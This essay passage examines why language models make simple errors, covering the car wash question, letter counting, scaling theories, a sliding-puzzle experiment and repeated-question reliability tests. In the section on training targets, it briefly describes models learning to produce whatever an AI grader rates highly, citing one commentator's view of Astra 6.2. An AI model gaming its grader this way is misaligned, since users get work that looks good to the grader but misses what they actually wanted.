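A model can also get the car wash question right without considering the car, because it tends to recommend driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. They tested ten models on both versions of each pair.

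The models chose correctly 73% of the time when something had to be at the destination, such as the car at a car wash, and at least 92% of the time for other kinds of unstated requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. When the edit removed the requirement, they still chose the more laborious option in 12% to 39% of trials, depending on the model, compared with about 10% for human raters. Some correct answers about car washes may therefore reflect a general preference for caution.

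### Is the question unfair?

Some people blamed the wording, since the question doesn't say where the car is. One person quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* called it a "stupid and unclear example". Walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash, but then the owner would need a second car to drive there and would be unlikely to ask. Most of the wrong answers discuss fuel, parking and cold engines rather than assuming the car is already there.

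Jo tested the objection by adding the missing fact to the prompt. With the added detail that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, Sonnet 4.5 was right in six of 20 runs instead of none. The missing location may therefore explain some of the failures, but the model was still wrong in 70% of the runs that included it.

A different addition worked much better. Jo instructed the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, a scheme people use to prepare for job interviews. This gave the model no information about where the car was, but it was right in 17 of 20 runs. Its description of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 of those runs and about the person in the three failures. Jo's explanation is that once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, it produces the rest of the answer with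 that sentence in its context.

This was a small pilot on one model, and the fix is fragile. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs when the prompt contained only the interview scheme. When the same scheme was part of a long prompt from a working product, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one version and six of 20 with another.

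It is also unclear whether such instructions help with other questions. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, such as to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a reliable improvement on their pairs, and it was small. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse when told to list the conditions, because it applied requirements that weren't there.

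Another defence of the models is that people would fail too. Opper had the data company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, compared with 20% in the models' runs. More than a quarter of the people still got it wrong. Wunderlich, who had expected people to do better, notes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, with seven right answers out of ten. Ten runs are too few to say so with much confidence, since that score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

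Some of the people's wrong answers were probably slips from inattention, since they only had to press one of two buttons. The models also had to explain their choice, and they gave reasons for walking.

This is still a silly error despite the human result, because people can immediately recognise a mistake that they might make themselves. Most of those who chose "walk" would presumably see the problem as soon as someone asked them what they were going to wash, but Opper's control didn't include that question.

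Li and colleagues' raters chose the intended answer 96.5% of the time when the unstated requirement applied, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped scenarios on which the raters disagreed. Judging by its catalogue number, the car wash scenario was among 15 that failed the researchers' checks even after a rewrite. The recorded reason doesn't show which check it failed, so the problem may have been awkward wording.

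### The upside-down cup

Phil Nguyen, who makes videos in which he gives chatbots odd requests, told several of them that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup is upside down, so he only has to turn it over. According to IBM's article, the chatbots answered that drinking from it was impossible, and ChatGPT replied that it must be a gag gift or a novelty cup. When Nguyen showed ChatGPT a photograph, it still called the cup unusable. When he turned the cup the right way up on camera, it replied that this must be a reversible cup.

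Marina Danilevsky, a senior research scientist at IBM, said in the article that an LLM doesn't learn from a mistake until its developers train it further. Its parameters do stay fixed until then, but a model can still use what the user has told it earlier in the same conversation, so this doesn't explain why ChatGPT failed to use the hints. Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually dropped its car wash answer after a single question.

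A wrong answer may make it harder for the model to correct itself, since everything the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. Jo suggests that this happened with the interview scheme, where the model sometimes stuck to a carefully argued recommendation to walk. But Jo saw only four failures with that scheme, alone or combined with details about the car, and the model corrected itself in two of them. Nobody has run an experiment like the distance one on the cup problem, so the cause of that failure is a guess.

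### Letters and decimals

"How many r's are in strawberry?" became a famous test of chatbots in 2024 because they kept answering two. The word has three.

As with "barrier", the likely cause is that models receive tokens instead of letters. Software cuts the word up, perhaps into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each token with an identifying number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. During training, the model learns what text tends to come before and after "berry", and most of that text is about fruit. It can learn the spelling only from text that reveals it, such as spelling lists, rhymes and typing errors.

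Writing the word out letter by letter helps because most of the letters then become separate tokens.

The car wash question is a fairer test because it contains everything the model needs to answer it. Asking a model to count the r's in "strawberry" is more like asking someone who has only ever heard the word. Miscounting still looks silly to users, and it matters to anyone who relies on a model to check spelling, but it is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

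Karpathy's question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger also became a popular test. Tokens may contribute to the usual wrong answer, 9.11, because a model may receive the digits after the decimal points as "11" and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. The model may also have learned from software versions and numbered sections in its training text, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Both explanations are plausible, and both may be true, but they are less certain than the explanation for the letters.

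Both questions and their answers have been online since 2024, so an unfamiliar word or a new pair of decimals makes a better test of a model released in 2026.

### How a known failure gets repaired

As with the miscount in "barrier", a viral failure can disappear for reasons other than a larger model, so its disappearance is weak evidence about the effect of scaling. Danilevsky told IBM's writer that people could no longer reproduce the car wash or the cup failure at home, because the examples were on Reddit and had "been learned". Opper's later polls show that the car wash failure still occurred. But when a model starts to answer a famous question correctly, it may have learned the answer from published examples.

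Chris Hay, a distinguished scientist at IBM, gives another explanation in the same article, that the models that fail are typically smaller or have "thinking" switched off. The evidence for size is weak. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's lightweight models, was right all ten times in Opper's test, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were wrong every time. Horrocks found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed in both of its modes, while Qwen3.6-Plus, which he describes as larger, failed in all three. Li and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models and found that the 14-billion-parameter model favoured walking more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter one.

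Hay has a better case on reasoning. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed Horrocks's test with thinking switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it switched on. This improvement comes from inference compute, but it isn't dependable. In April, DeepSeek's R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and gave walking as its final answer.

Tools can also repair a failure. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, was right in four of Opper's ten runs, but for the wrong reason. In the later poll, it recommended driving because the car has to be there, identified the question as the "car wash test" and explained why many models get it wrong. In another Opper poll, it again cited accounts of the test. The user gets the right answer, but it may depend on other people having written about this exact question.

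The product around a model may also change the result. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft's Copilot. However, Horrocks added an instruction not to search and to use only its own reasoning only in the Copilot test, so either the product or the instruction may have made the difference.

Training is the hardest cause to trace, because developers may have trained a model on the car wash question or many like it, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek's R1 passed Horrocks's test in May after an update, but he doesn't say why. Anthropic's models all passed in the mode that lets them adjust how much they reason, and he couldn't tell whether they had adjusted it better or had been trained on the question.

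Some apparent fixes may be due to chance, as with the retested GPT-3 prompts. Horrocks generally ran each version of a system once per setting, so chance could explain DeepSeek's recovery. It could also explain some of the apparent decline at Mistral. Mistral's new default model got none of three runs right in May, while the old one had got two right.

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
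| Luck | Run the old and new versions many times |
| More reasoning | Switch reasoning off |
| Web search or another tool | Switch the tool off |
| Training on this exact question | Ask new questions with the same structure |
| Training on many similar questions | Search the training data, or train a copy without them |
| A larger model | Train models that differ only in size |

Users can repeat a question and often switch off reasoning and search, but only the developer of a closed model can inspect its training data or train a smaller version for comparison. Outsiders may not know which model they are testing. The four GPT models in Horrocks's test gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when thinking was off. He inferred that they shared one way of producing the response, although the menu listed them as separate models.

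## Theoretical arguments that scaling will or will not remove silly errors

Researchers outside the large AI labs can rarely train models that differ only in size, so much of the dispute about scaling rests on theory. The theories differ on which errors training removes first, and under several, errors could keep getting rarer without ever disappearing.

### Better prediction and rarer knowledge

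The best-known argument for scaling is the scaling hypothesis. In its strong form, it holds that a simple, uniform neural network will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Gwern defended it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after GPT-3 came out in 2020.

One argument that scaling will remove silly errors starts from the fact that human writing relies on logic, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects, mostly without mentioning them. A model that predicts this writing as well as possible has to learn these things. Larger models trained on more text predict better, so with enough scale, the errors that come from lacking such knowledge should disappear.

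Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the actual next character a probability *p*, that character adds −log₂ *p* bits to the loss. A probability of 1 therefore adds nothing, and a probability of one half adds one bit. A program that guesses at random averages eight bits per character. Gwern roughly estimates that learning how common each letter is lowers this to about five bits, that sentences start to make sense at about two, and that people reach about 0.7.

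Gwern argues that once a language model has used up the easy gains, even glaring errors add very little to its loss. In his example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", anybody would notice the wrong pronoun. But a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses only one bit over the 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern puts rarer slips, such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, below ten-thousandths of a bit. He sums this up as "The last bits are deepest". At that point, the model can improve further only by learning the things it looks foolish for not knowing.

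The same figures also weaken Gwern's argument. If an error adds almost nothing to the loss, the model may gain more by memorising extra facts than by correcting it. Gwern raised this worry himself, and also wondered whether enough text exists. He was persuaded after GPT-3, because its loss fell about as earlier results had predicted and it could do things, such as simple arithmetic, that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do.

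His explanation of the arithmetic is the strongest part of the case. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so it memorises first. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and eventually the general method predicts better. This is a good reason to expect scale to fix errors on tasks that appear in text in endless variety. It doesn't extend to tasks with only a few examples, because a model can do just as well by memorising them.

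### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mathematical model of what a network learns and when. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a method of calculation, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. In their model, a network learns the most frequently used pieces first, and a larger network has room for more. The frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*-th most used piece helps predict a given token with probability proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + α), where α is a positive constant.

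If a network has learned the first *n* pieces, its avoidable loss comes only from tokens that need a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later pieces gives

avoidable loss ∝ 1/*n*^α.

If each piece takes about the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, and the avoidable loss falls as a power of that size.

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to decide whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the networks grew, the average loss fell smoothly. But on any single subtask, the networks went from failure to success fairly abruptly, and they learned the common subtasks before the rare ones.

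If language works in the same way, scaling will remove known failures one after another, but rarer ones will always remain. Alexander would keep finding that old failures had gone while Marcus kept finding new ones. The order in which failures disappear would have nothing to do with what people find easy. Models would learn a piece of common sense that rarely helps to predict text later than much specialist knowledge that appears in print more often.

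Real language models follow this pattern less closely. In Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, across the first six models, but the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit. Prediction of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. They suggest that predicting such tokens takes many pieces of knowledge or skill at once, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

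They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and grouped those that seemed to use the same skill. On a logarithmic plot, group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory requires about −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model so that a network learns many pieces gradually and in parallel. A failure would then become less frequent before disappearing. This would better fit the car wash question, which some of Opper's models answered correctly only some of the time.

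### How fast a power law removes errors

Suppose that the rate of silly errors *E* also follows a power law, this time in training compute *C*:

*E* ∝ *C*^(−*a*).

The exponent *a* then matters a great deal. The two values below are illustrative, not measured. The last column uses the fall from 2% to 0.1% in the earlier example of a million easy questions.

| Exponent *a* | Errors removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the errors | Compute needed to go from 2% to 0.1% |
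|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times | about 10 trillion times |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times | about 22,000 times |

With the smaller exponent, a developer who spends ten times as much removes only a fifth of the errors. If the exponent is 0.1, scaling alone would never make silly errors rare, because that would require ten trillion times today's compute, which nobody can provide.

The known curves for loss don't settle which exponent is right. In the formula that Gwern uses for GPT-3, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.048. Ten times the compute lowers loss by about 10%, and halving it would take nearly 1.9 million times the compute. But loss is an average over all text. A model that always picks the most probable answer stops making an error as soon as the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one, so an error rate can fall much faster than the loss.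 It can also fall more slowly if the errors depend on rare knowledge.

### Smoothness needs more parameters

Another argument for size starts from brittleness. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a function can react to changes in its input. It is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much.

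Fitting *n* examples normally takes about *n* parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more. If each example consists of *d* numbers, and a network with *p* parameters fits the data closely enough, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

√(*nd*/*p*).

With only *n* parameters, the constant is at least about √*d*, which is large for inputs made of many numbers, such as images. Reducing it to about 1 requires at least *nd* parameters, *d* times as many as are needed just to fit the data.

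The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise that the inputs don't determine, and that the network fits the data more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise. The network's output must change smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points scattered evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition.

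The proof relies mainly on the last condition. A nearly constant function is very unlikely to match *n* noisy labels. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, the chance is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) noticeably different functions. So for any of them to fit the data, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to image classifiers, in a discussion they call highly speculative. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 14 million images. If these vary along a couple of thousand dimensions, far fewer than their number of pixels, a robust classifier needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had between 100 million and one billion, so they may have fallen short of robustness because they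 were too small.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) broadens the result by dropping the isoperimetry condition, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as examples that depend on one another.

The law is weak evidence that scaling will remove silly errors, because it only sets a minimum size for a network to fit the data smoothly. A very large network may still be just as erratic as one that is too small. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network starts to memorise noise.

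Smoothness also would not fix some silly errors. When Li and colleagues replaced a couch with a lamp, the right answer reversed, so a model that barely reacted to the change answered incorrectly.

### Does a text predictor have a model of the world?

Marcus argues that a system with a proper model of the world would keep track of people, objects and causes, and so would not make ridiculous mistakes. Language models make such mistakes even after training on huge amounts of text. He infers that they learn how people use sequences of words, and that more text will make them better at this without giving them a model of the world. He therefore expects new versions to remain easy to break.

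Marcus wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that the failures are evidence, though not proof, that scaling will not be enough, and that after such a well-funded trial of scaling the field should seriously consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that scaling up the existing types of network would be enough for general intelligence and reliable reasoning at less than 20%.

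Alexander answers on Astral Codex Ten that people don't have proper world models either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. A five-year-old he tested got some of the questions wrong, but nobody thinks she lacks a part of the brain that adults have. His theory is that the ability to model the world develops gradually out of simpler pattern recognition, in a child or in a growing network. He gave the theory close to 50-50 odds of being right.

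He also cites the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man said that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. This is a poor example of a missing world model, because the man may have understood the question but declined to take a stranger's word for it.

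Alexander is right that an occasional silly mistake can't show that a system has no world model, or people wouldn't have one either. But his argument doesn't show that scaling produces one. If world models come in degrees, we have to measure how often the system goes wrong and on what.

Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody has run this test, because developers have also added a great deal of post-training, reasoning and tools as they made models bigger.

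A 2026 analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation described the problem in Marcus's terms, but it soon became outdated. It covered 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, both models identified the effects of single actions but couldn't combine them into a working model of the game. By the sixth step of one game, Opus had identified that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

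Both models scored below 1%. But in September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. This general approach to AI can therefore supply what the earlier models lacked, though the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from size.

Marcus's preferred remedy is to combine language models with explicit symbols, and he put the chance that AI will need explicit symbols at 80%. A language model would be one component of a larger system, alongside a memory for storing, looking up and comparing statements. This is close to what Lenat wanted from CYC. The advantage is that a rule such as "a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it there" applies even if people rarely write it down.

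But somebody or something still has to recognise that the rule is relevant. An explicit store would help more with missing knowledge than with failures like the car wash answers, where the models usually had the knowledge but didn't use it.

### Errors that follow the probability of the text

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace many odd failures to next-word prediction, or autoregression. They argue that a model trained this way will favour probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

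Their main example is a simple cipher that shifts each letter of a message 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has only one correct solution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model should give to an output is

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a solution fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the solution is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong solution a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. A model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so the second factor always has some influence.

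GPT-4 decoded one cipher as saying that names "were changed for security reasons", when the correct solution was "were chanted". If the decoding favoured "chanted" by ten to one, but "changed" was 50 times as common in such a sentence, the combined odds would be five to one in favour of "changed".

These odds are invented, but GPT-4 has shown the bias they illustrate. It decoded 51% of messages when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was probable text and 53% when it wasn't. Models also tended to count the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, because round numbers are more common in text.

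The models also made more errors on rare tasks, as they did on rare answers. People online often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder but much less common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts and fewer than 3% for every other shift. The models did well on a spelling test that McCoy and colleagues gave them, so tokenization alone doesn't explain these failures.

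The theory is only that improbable cases are harder for language models, so scaling could still help a lot. If a better model's reading of the cipher favoured "chanted" by a thousand to one, that would outweigh the word's 50-to-one disadvantage. The theory predicts that error rates can fall everywhere but remain higher where the right answer is unusual, as it is when the right advice is to drive 50 metres.

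A follow-up study of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, supports this (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). The model did much better than earlier ones, particularly on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable solutions to 92% for the most probable.

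Despite its near-perfect scores, o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order also seemed as easy for it as ordinary sorting, but when McCoy and colleagues used lists in which every word began with "i", it did substantially worse on the reverse order. A model can therefore pass an easy test and still have a weakness that a harder test would reveal. The improvement from earlier models to o1 is not evidence about the effect of size, because o1 differed from them in its training and inference compute.

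McCoy and colleagues suggest that a complete cure may need components that don't work by probability, such as a module that runs Python code.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that no model, whatever its size, can avoid hallucinations, a term it uses for wrong outputs in general. Its theorems concern much stranger questions than everyday ones such as whether to walk to a car wash.

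One proof numbers all the models and all the possible inputs, then defines the "true" answer to each input as something other than what the model with the same number outputs. Each model is therefore wrong about at least one input. This doesn't show that models must get ordinary questions wrong, such as those about car washes, because the answers to those questions don't depend on a list of models.

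One error among infinitely many inputs implies nothing about the error rate. A lookup table could correctly answer every question in a hypothetical pool of a million easy ones, so no theorem can rule out a model that does the same.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must be wrong infinitely often. Their proof contains a slip, because it matches input *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is just *k*, so each model is still guaranteed only one error. The proof is easy to repair by going through the list of models repeatedly, but the objection about made-up truths still applies.

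Another theorem concerns a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, a finite table of corrections would turn it into a program that was always right, so every language model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. The argument is sound, but all the errors could be on programs longer than any that people will ever write.

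The results about arbitrary facts are closer to everyday use. If a fact follows from no general pattern, it has to appear in the training data and the model has to store it, and a model of limited size can't store everything. When McCoy and colleagues asked models for the birthdays of public figures, accuracy depended heavily on how common the name was. More parameters and data should help with such facts, although there will always be more obscure ones. But getting an obscure person's birthday wrong isn't a silly error, because most people wouldn't know the answer or notice the mistake.

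### Training targets and the 15 puzzle

Karpathy explains jaggedness mainly by what developers can check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether an answer was right. A computer can give this signal automatically for a program that has to pass tests or a mathematical problem with a known answer, but not easily for advice or writing. Models of any size should therefore improve fastest at coding and mathematics and lag in other areas.

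The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports how he applied this to two groups of people who talk past each other. One group has seen ChatGPT's free voice mode get simple questions wrong, and the other has watched a paid coding system work alone for an hour and reorganise a large program. He thinks both groups accurately describe the systems they have seen.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because many silly errors are easy to check. One line of code can count the letters in a word, and a short program can check tic-tac-toe moves. Developers also have to consider a task worth training on, and few customers pay for letter counting. Everyday errands are harder to cover because nobody has an answer key for all the ones people might ask about, even though anyone can grade an answer to the car wash question.

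Using another AI system as the grader might widen the range of tasks that can be graded, but the model may then learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but Karpathy's account would lead us to expect it.

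A small experiment shows how training can produce this kind of unevenness. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language with 17 symbols: 15 for the tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. Each "sentence" lists the starting board and then every move of a solution.

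Bhatia drew a million boards at random, solved them with a standard program and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the solutions. He then tested it on 3,000 new random boards, and it solved all but two. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

He next gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to move a stuck tile. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so a user checking its confidence would have had no warning.

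This happens because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. The model did see a million solutions that ended with a correct last move and a full stop. But each nearly finished board in those solutions came after a long series of moves, and the model learned to finish only in that context.

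More data of the same kind would fix the problem very slowly. A thousand times as many random boards would include only about 330 within 20 moves of the solution. A developer could exceed that with almost no effort by adding 400 such boards by hand, so it matters a great deal what developers choose to train on.

Real language models are trained on text that contains far more easy material than hard, not on a random draw. The puzzle is a better guide to things too obvious for people to write down.

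Errors on neglected tasks could also go unnoticed while the total error rate falls roughly as a power law. Suppose a model makes silly errors on 2% of questions. Of this, 1.9 percentage points fall with an exponent of 0.3 as compute grows, while the remaining 0.1 points come from tasks that training never touches and don't fall. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the total is about 0.34%, which looks like excellent progress. After a further thousandfold increase, it is about 0.13%, and more compute will not remove roughly three quarters of the remaining errors.

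## Tests that ask the same easy question many times

Testers can ask a model the same easy question several times to learn whether it fails occasionally or every time. A model that answers 98% of easy questions correctly might occasionally get any of them wrong, or it might always fail the same 2%. Users would notice the difference, because asking again usually corrects an occasional mistake but doesn't help with a question the model always fails.

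### Right once or right every time

The two usual measures are pass@k (at least one of *k* attempts is correct) and pass^k (all of them are). If a model has a probability *p* of answering a particular question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

A model that answers a question correctly 75% of the time has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in four tries (pass@4) and a 32% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). Pass@4 is relevant to a programmer who can run four candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^4 is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot the same kind of question every day and acts on the answers without checking them.

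Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, the obvious estimate of pass^k is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, but on average this comes out too high. The usual estimator avoids the problem by counting. It considers every possible way to pick *k* of the *n* attempts and takes the share in which all the picked attempts were correct:

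estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose a model answers a question six times and misses once. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts, and only five of them leave out the miss, so the estimated pass^4 is 1/3.

| Correct answers out of six | Estimated pass@4 | Estimated pass^4 |
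|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

One miss seems to lower the score a lot. A model whose true success rate is five in six has a true pass^4 of 48%, which doesn't appear in any row of the table. The model would get all six attempts right about a third of the time and score 100%, but its estimates would average 48% over many repetitions. The estimate is therefore very rough for a single question and becomes useful when a test averages it over many questions.

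### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test that uses pass^k as its main score, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 500 pilot questions from widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed AI models making elementary mistakes, from public lists of failures, and from elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the questions into 23 skills, such as basic arithmetic and following formatting instructions. They then wrote new questions for each skill, so that the test questions would not be in the models' training data.

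A new question had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. These criteria are close to the definition of a silly error. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues put each question four times to each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. A question also had to cause at least one mistake in these 20 attempts, and 321 questions qualified.

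The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four and covers 20 of the skills. Each family has one of the qualifying questions, called a seed, and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt pairs a picture with the question "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" (The answer is four.) Another shows a neon sign and requires the colour of the third letter of each word.

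Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. They sampled each prompt six times, without web search, code or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer usually puts before the user's question). The main score is family pass^4, the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four prompts in a family four times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The five best models averaged 85.8%, with Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the score, which requires only one success in four attempts.

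Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The size of the gap depends heavily on how many attempts the tester asks for. A model with a 99% chance of success on each attempt would score almost 100% on the lenient measure and 85% on the strict one. With eight attempts per prompt instead of four, its strict score would fall to about 72%. The gap is useful for comparing models on this exam, but a gap of 15 points isn't by itself evidence of a serious weakness.

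### What 92.4% means

The press misread Astra's score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. Faisal explains the scoring correctly, but the summary above the article says the best model fails "nearly 8% of the time". Astra failed 7.6% of families, and one wrong answer among 16 is enough to fail a family. The share of wrong answers can be far smaller, depending on how the errors are distributed.

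| Distribution of errors | Share of answers that are wrong if family pass^4 is 92.4% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely on every attempt | 0.5% |
| One prompt always wrong in 7.6% of families | 1.9% |
| All four prompts always wrong in 7.6% of families | 7.6% |

The top figure is 1 − 0.924^(1/16). One question in thirteen would be right only if whole families failed together every time.

Faisal reports that Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so its actual error rate was about 2.2%, or one answer in 45. If errors had been equally likely on every attempt, Astra would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did much better than that, so its errors must cluster in a few families.

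The scoring method gives a rough idea of how few families had errors. Under the usual estimator, a family loses two thirds of its credit if one of its 24 sampled answers is wrong, and more if others are wrong too. Astra lost the equivalent of full credit for about 10.3 families. It therefore made mistakes in at least 11 families, since none can lose more than its full credit, and in at most 15, since each family with a mistake loses at least two thirds. It answered at least 121 of the 136 families without error. Its 2.2% error rate is about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, so the families with errors averaged about five to seven each.

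If Astra's lenient score of 100% means that it solved every prompt at least once in four attempts, then there were no prompts on this exam that it could never solve. More likely, it solved a small number of prompts only some of the time. Ten families that each contained two or three prompts that Astra had a 50% chance of solving would produce roughly its scores.

A user can sometimes catch errors of this kind by asking the question twice and checking further if the answers differ. If a model is equally likely to get a prompt right or wrong, two separate answers will disagree at least half the time. Asking twice would help much less with the car wash question, which most of the models in Opper's test got wrong every time.

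Because Astra's errors cluster, 92.4% also overstates how well it would do on a series of different questions. If someone drew 16 prompts at random from the whole exam and asked each once, Astra would have only about a 70% chance of getting them all right, since every new prompt might be one of the troublesome ones. The work of an AI agent that goes through a long series of different steps is closer to this than to answering one family of questions repeatedly.

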